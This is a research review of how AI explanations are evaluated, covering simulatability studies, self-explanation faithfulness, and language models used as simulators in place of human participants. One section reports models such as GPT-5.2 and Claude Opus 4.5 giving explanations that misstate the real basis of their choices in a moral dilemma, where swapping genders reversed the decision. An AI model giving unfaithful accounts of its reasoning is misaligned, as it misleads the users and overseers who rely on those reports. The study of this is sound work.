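Hong and Roth gave the same task to language models acting as judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose by about 31 points on average and GPT-4.1's by about 15. Even if such judges were good stand-ins for people, these gains wouldn't be comparable with the two-point gain above, because people had to guess, while the judges could decline to answer, which the researchers counted as a wrong prediction.

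The table shows how much this mattered when GPT-4.1 read GPT-4's step-by-step explanations. The figures are averages over the seven kinds of follow-up, calculated from the published results.

| GPT-4.1 as judge | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-ups it answered | 64% | 81% |
| Correct, with no answer counted as wrong | 54% | 70% |
| Correct when it answered | 84% | 86% |
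| Correct if it had tossed a coin instead of declining | 72% | 79% |

Most of the 16-point gain came from the judge declining fewer questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only two points, but the extra questions were probably harder, so that figure somewhat understates the benefit of the explanations. The gain is about 7 points in the coin-toss row, which is closer to what people had to do. The judge also worked on a larger set of questions than the students did. Some published rows for the other style of explanation can't be right, because they show more correct predictions than answers.

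The explanations in this study came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, but the human participants saw only GPT-4's. GPT-4 was nearly three years old by then, so their results don't show how useful a current model's explanations are.

### Step-by-step reasoning and quoted evidence

A researcher can also explain a language model from outside, much as LIME does. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth compared this approach with self-explanations. Three small open models of seven or eight billion parameters answered questions about short passages. The judge, GPT-5 mini, then tried to predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage.

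The researchers put both kinds of explanation into words by inserting the most influential sentence or words into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They also had a language model turn the selected evidence into more fluent prose. The table gives the rise in the share of answers that the judge predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Gain, depending on the model |
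|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18 to 24 points |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 10 to 17 points |
| Most influential sentence and words, in a template | 8 to 9 points |
| Reason written after the answer | 3 to 4 points |
| Influential evidence, rewritten fluently | about 2 points |
| Most influential words, in a template | −1 to 1 point |

Fluent wording alone helped the judge little. A plain template with a quoted sentence helped more than either the rewritten evidence or the explanation the model wrote after answering. The judge already had the whole passage, so the quotation added only a hint about which part the model had used.

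The large gain from step-by-step reasoning needs checking. In one of the two examples that Hong and Roth print, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model wrote in its reasoning that the passage doesn't mention that office, so the reasoning seems to be about the follow-up rather than the original question. If this happened often, the judge could find the answer in the reasoning instead of predicting it. Hong and Roth mention such leaks as a possible explanation but doubt that they account for the whole gain, because step-by-step reasoning also helped when they trained a smaller model to imitate the original.

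They also gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved exact predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points, and of the other two models' answers by 18 points on average. So about three quarters of the benefit came from information about the passage and task that helped predict any of the models.

### Newer models, and what they know about themselves

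Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Many older tests planted a misleading hint in the question and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned using it. Newer models follow such hints less often, so those tests have little left to measure. Mayne and colleagues instead turned records from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, into 7,000 pairs of questions. The two records in each pair were real and differed in at most two features, so a question about one patient might be followed by a question about a similar but older patient.

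Five other language models predicted each answer to the follow-up with and without the self-explanation. Since there is less to gain when predictions are already good, the researchers divided the simulation gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is 30%. Explanations from every model helped on average, raising accuracy by 4 to 11 points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. The benefit ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Even a perfect explanation couldn't bring the score to 100%, because some models answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, this inconsistency alone limited the normalised gain to at most 78%.

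To test whether self-explanations draw on information that only the model itself has, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a different family's model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations helped slightly more in all five families, with the other model's explanation providing roughly nine tenths of the benefit in each. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 36% with the model's own explanation and 32% with another model's.

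Mayne and colleagues take the remaining tenth as evidence of self-knowledge. Part of it might arise because some models have access to their own hidden reasoning when they explain an answer, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 family, which doesn't produce such reasoning. Alternatively, a model may tend to emphasise the same factors whenever it writes about a subject. Its explanations would then be informative even if it didn't inspect how it reached the answer.

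An explanation can also be badly wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and explained that it would avoid active measures because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Even with the explanation, all five predictors were wrong in about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models and 15% for the smallest. In the income task, these failures were more common when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Most of the failures therefore probably reflect difficulty in describing complicated judgements rather than an effort to hide bias.

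The newest models in these experiments date from late 2025, so applying the results to models released in 2026 is an extrapolation. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family explained themselves better than smaller ones, but the commercial families showed no clear trend with size, and more reasoning effort brought little improvement. It would therefore be risky to assume that newer models' explanations are more informative just because the models are more capable. Mayne and colleagues used only language models as predictors, so they didn't test whether the explanations help people predict a model's behavior.

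### What people expect from a model

People draw conclusions about a model from the answers they see, even without reading explanations. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements covering 79 kinds of task. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates at all, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would.

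These expectations can make a more capable model perform worse in use. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who understands A's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The same user sees B solve a multivariable calculus problem, assumes it can do easier ones, and gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable problems. B gets only two thirds right, although it can answer every question A can.

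Vafa and colleagues used the survey data to model how people generalise and compared several language models. When the stakes were low, larger models matched people's expectations better. When the stakes were high, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them, because a few good answers made people overconfident. A model's own explanation could correct this overconfidence, but only if it describes the model's limits accurately.

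Explanations can also make people expect too much of a model. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read language models' answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, got between 50% and 63% of the chosen questions right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when those answers were no more likely to be right.

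The choice of questions may have exaggerated how much participants overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers picked questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the multiple-choice sets contained an unusually large share that the models were unsure about. Participants who expected normal performance would have overestimated accuracy for that reason alone. But the choice of questions can't explain the effect of length.

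Steyvers and colleagues also tested explanations whose opening words expressed more or less confidence depending on the probability the model had assigned to its answer. With these explanations, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This method works only if the model assigns lower probabilities to answers that are more likely to be wrong, which the model in Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment often did not do.

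## Language models as stand-ins for human participants

Hong and Roth used language models as judges, and Mayne and colleagues used them as predictors. In both cases, the models did a job that earlier researchers had given to people. Researchers call this *automated simulatability* and call the program that makes the predictions a *simulator*.

The main reason for using simulators is cost. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran a small language model through 24,560 versions of a test for about $7. Each version had 20 predictions, so the model made nearly half a million, compared with 2,166 by the students in Hase and Bansal's study.

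A typical test goes like this:

1. Describe the task to the simulator, perhaps with a global explanation of the studied model.
2. Show it some examples with the studied model's outputs, perhaps with a local explanation of each.
3. Ask it to predict the studied model's outputs on new cases, without explanations.
4. Repeat the test with the explanations removed and everything else unchanged, and calculate the simulation gain.

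Whether this gain says anything about people is a separate question.

### From trained students to language models

The first simulators had to be trained. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), Pruthi and colleagues treat the studied model as a teacher and train student models to copy its outputs. They train one student on the outputs alone and another on both the outputs and explanations. They then measure how often each student agrees with the teacher on new cases, without giving either student explanations.

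*Learning to Scaffold* (2022) states the assumption behind this approach, that good explanations should help a student model copy its teacher better than bad explanations or none. The student must also be limited, for example by a simpler design or less data, or it might copy the teacher well without explanations. The benefit therefore depends on which student the researcher picks, and Pruthi and colleagues suggest averaging over several students and amounts of training data.

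An explanation may also help a student model for reasons that have nothing to do with people. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) fed maps of word importance from one translation model (the teacher) into a smaller one (the student). Maps based on the teacher's *attention*, the part of the network that weights the words of a sentence, were among the most helpful. The researchers then trained another network to reproduce the maps, and it best reproduced the ones that had helped the student most. All these networks were transformers, so the ranking may partly reflect which maps suit a transformer.

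*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) tries to get closer to a human study by giving the trained simulator the same information a participant would see. Language models made this easier because they can read a participant's instructions without special training. In 2023, Mills and colleagues introduced ALMANACS, a benchmark that uses simulatability to compare several types of explanation of language models.

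ConSim extended the approach to explanations based on *concepts*, which are patterns in a network's internal numbers. Researchers label each concept with the words that activate it most strongly and estimate how much it contributes to each answer. For a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies, one concept might be labelled "D.D.S., dentistry, teeth" and count in favour of "dentist".

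Poché and colleagues compared five ways of extracting concepts. Non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first overall, while two other methods ranked below giving no explanation. Three simulators, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5, produced similar rankings. But explanations made no detectable difference when GPT-4o mini was given the class names, and clearly helped only after the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0".

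### Scoring well without the explanation

Poché and mostly new colleagues investigated this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026). They broadly reproduced ConSim's ranking, then tested concepts, LIME's word weights and written reasons as explanations. The studied models classified biographies, film reviews, news stories and short texts expressing emotions. As in Hase and Bansal's design, the studied model was right on half of the cases.

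In the most minimal version of the test, the simulators got only a description of the task and the names of the classes. They had no information about the studied model, since they saw none of its outputs and no explanations, but they still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

On a balanced test,

score = ½ × share of right outputs matched + ½ × share of wrong outputs matched

| Right outputs matched | Wrong outputs matched | Score |
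|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 40% | 0.7 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.7 |

A simulator that always gave the true answer would be in the first row. To reach 0.7, a simulator has to match at least 40% of the studied model's errors, and more if it fails to match any of the model's correct outputs.

Task priors can raise the score even when the cases are balanced, if the same cases are hard for both the participant and the model. The earlier calculation assumed that a participant is as likely to know the right answer when the model is wrong as when it is right. Suppose a biography describes a surgeon who operates on jaws and mentions teeth in every sentence. The classifier answers "dentist", and so does a simulator that has never seen the classifier's outputs. People could make the same mistake, so balanced tests with human participants have this weakness too. Subtracting the score of a group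 without explanations removes much of the effect of priors, but leaves less room for explanations to help.

With only small changes in the score, the researchers suspected that simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves. Several results fit this:

- Simulators usually gave the same answer with and without examples or explanations. On long film reviews from the website IMDB, they gave the true answer nearly every time, whatever else was in the prompt.
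- On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described its main "dentist" concept as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified". Another offered "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", counting against "dentist". Both methods averaged 0.712.
- Telling the simulator to imitate another classifier, even where it would disagree, generally lowered the score.
- Explanations helped most with emotions that are easily confused, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators did worse by themselves.

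The researchers say this doesn't prove the simulators ignored the explanations, which may have contained little useful information. In the experiments described earlier, LIME's word weights for text didn't clearly help people either, so a small gain could be the correct result. The dentist example is harder to explain away, because a test of explanations should distinguish a sensible description from an irrelevant one.

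### Hiding the class names

ConSim replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1" so that the simulator couldn't answer from general knowledge. Without examples or explanations, the simulator should then do no better than chance.

The 2026 paper shows that explanations can reveal the hidden class names. The researchers invented a useless explanation that gives each class a single concept, the class's own name, so the explanation for the answer "surgeon" is "surgeon". This adds nothing when the names are visible, but when they are hidden it tells the simulator that Class_0 means "surgeon", and the simulator can go back to classifying the biographies itself. This explanation scored higher than every real concept method, though it contained no information about how the studied model behaves.

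Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because "D.D.S., teeth" reveals the class almost as clearly as "dentist". Since ConSim's methods differed mainly when the names were hidden, its ranking may partly measure how well each method's concepts reveal the names.

The paper recommends that researchers

- include many of the studied model's errors in the test;
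- add an explanation that only reveals the class, and distrust any ranking that it wins;
- use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report each one's results separately;
- repeat the test often enough for stable scores, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance;
- choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from what it learned in training.

The third recommendation matters because three of the four simulators showed small gains, but the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, didn't. All four had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning. A stronger simulator might make better use of an explanation, but it would probably also be better at solving the task without one.

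### Do the scores match people's?

Some researchers already use simulator scores to estimate how useful explanations are to people. Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (submitted July 2026), does this for explanations that highlight parts of a text, and justifies it by citing a positive correlation between trained simulators' scores and human results. The relevant chapter first appeared as a conference paper in 2025, before the work on shortcuts. That work also concerns prompted language models, so its criticisms don't directly apply to a simulator trained for the purpose.

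There is more direct evidence against trained simulators. According to *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Pruthi and colleagues' study with people gave significantly different results from their study with trained student models. The two kinds of simulator also don't always agree with each other. When Hong and Roth ranked the gains from explanations by both methods, the rankings for quoted words and sentences in a fixed template were weakly or negatively correlated. Two negatively correlated rankings can't both match people's.

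For prompted language models, ConSim relies on *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which repeated a human experiment with seven language models. The original participants learned how an app judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit or whether chemicals were safe. They rated explanations, predicted the app's answers and said how confident they were. The experiment had nine statistical outcomes, such as whether one type of explanation led to better predictions than another.

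The two best language models reproduced six of the nine outcomes. One of them, Qwen 2 72B, matched all the outcomes about prediction, which is encouraging for simulation tests, but the models did worst on confidence. This was one experiment with two similar types of explanation, and it may have been in the language models' training data. ConSim describes the result as a high correlation with human performance, which is generous for six matches out of nine. But it also lists as a limitation that there is "no actual proof" that people would produce a similar ranking.

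*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) provides the broadest comparison. It adapts five human studies for 14 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and correlates the models' rankings of the explanations with people's. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are in the same order, and −1 means they are in reverse order.

| What people did in the original study | Conditions or items compared | Average correlation |
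|---|---|---|
| Learned to predict a formula's answers about blood alcohol | 3 | 0.71 |
| Judged people's incomes with an AI's advice | 3 | 0.67 |
| Rated how likely they were to see a recommended film | 6 | 0.76 |
| Edited training data to improve a model | 3 | 0.57 |
| Rated their willingness to follow advice after a loan refusal | 200 plans (in the adapted version) | 0.51 |

The overall average was 0.65, and individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88. Only the first task closely resembles a test of understanding. In that task, the researchers replaced the alcohol formula with an invented one so that the language models couldn't recall it. Eight of the 14 models put the three conditions in the same order as people did.

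That is better than chance, but less impressive than it looks. Three conditions have only six possible orders, so a random order is exactly right one time in six and has a correlation of at least 0.5 with the right order half the time. The 14 models also learned from much of the same text, so they aren't 14 independent tests. The group that came first received five extra labelled examples as its explanation, which would help almost any learner.

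The average also leaves out a sixth test, in which the language models classified biographies. They did so well without explanations that explanations could barely improve their results. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* had the same problem with data from the same source.

### Why small differences are the hard case

Kenny and colleagues point out that a simulator can rank explanations correctly even if its scores are wrong. Call its error the gap between its score and people's score for the same explanation. The order is certain to survive if

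difference between the two errors < difference between people's two scores

In the blood-alcohol study, people averaged 63.6% with the best type of explanation and 59.0% without one, a difference of 4.6 points. If a simulator scored 25 points too high with the explanation and 28 too high without it, the errors would differ by 3 points, and the simulator would still score higher with the explanation, 88.6% to 87.0%. If the second error were 31 points, the simulator would score higher without the explanation, 90.0% to 88.6%.

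Most human experiments on explanations have found differences of only a few points, so small changes in a simulator's error could reverse the ranking. Errors of that size are plausible. In Hong and Roth's first study, explanations seemed to help language-model judges much more than people, though partly because the judges could decline to answer. Kenny and colleagues find simulators most reliable for explanations that differ greatly in kind and produce large differences in people.

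Running more tests on simulators can't show whether their results hold for people. Kenny and colleagues calculate that 100 cases are enough to reproduce about 93% of a simulator's comparisons, but this measures how stable the simulator's own ranking is. ConSim's many significant differences are also findings about its simulators, and would remain so with half a million more predictions.

### Questions for simulators and questions for people

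If the test rules out leaks and shortcuts, a simulator can show that an explanation contains usable information about a model, but not that people would find that information. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment, Grad-CAM maps helped a small neural network but not people.

Language models are also the right participants when they are the intended readers, for example when one model has to monitor another. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) makes the general point that claims about people need evidence that people and models respond alike, but claims about AI behaviour don't. It adds that simulated answers vary with the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and the model's assigned persona.

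Some questions require human participants because the answers depend on human limits. A simulator doesn't get bored or skim an explanation to finish sooner, and its response time doesn't indicate how hard a doctor would find a set of rules. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues say that interviews and studies of clinicians' actual trust also require people. They expect simulators to struggle in entirely new subjects too, which is in tension with the advice to use new tasks. A simulator may bypass the explanation on a familiar task but respond less like a person on an unfamiliar one. Invented data with a few numerical features, as in Kenny and colleagues' version of the alcohol study, may be a workable compromise, though it doesn't much resemble a doctor's work.

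Kenny and colleagues suggest using simulators to shortlist explanations and then testing the shortlist with people. This would save money, but researchers would miss any good explanation that the simulators wrongly rejected. They could check for such mistakes by including one or two low-ranked explanations in the human study.
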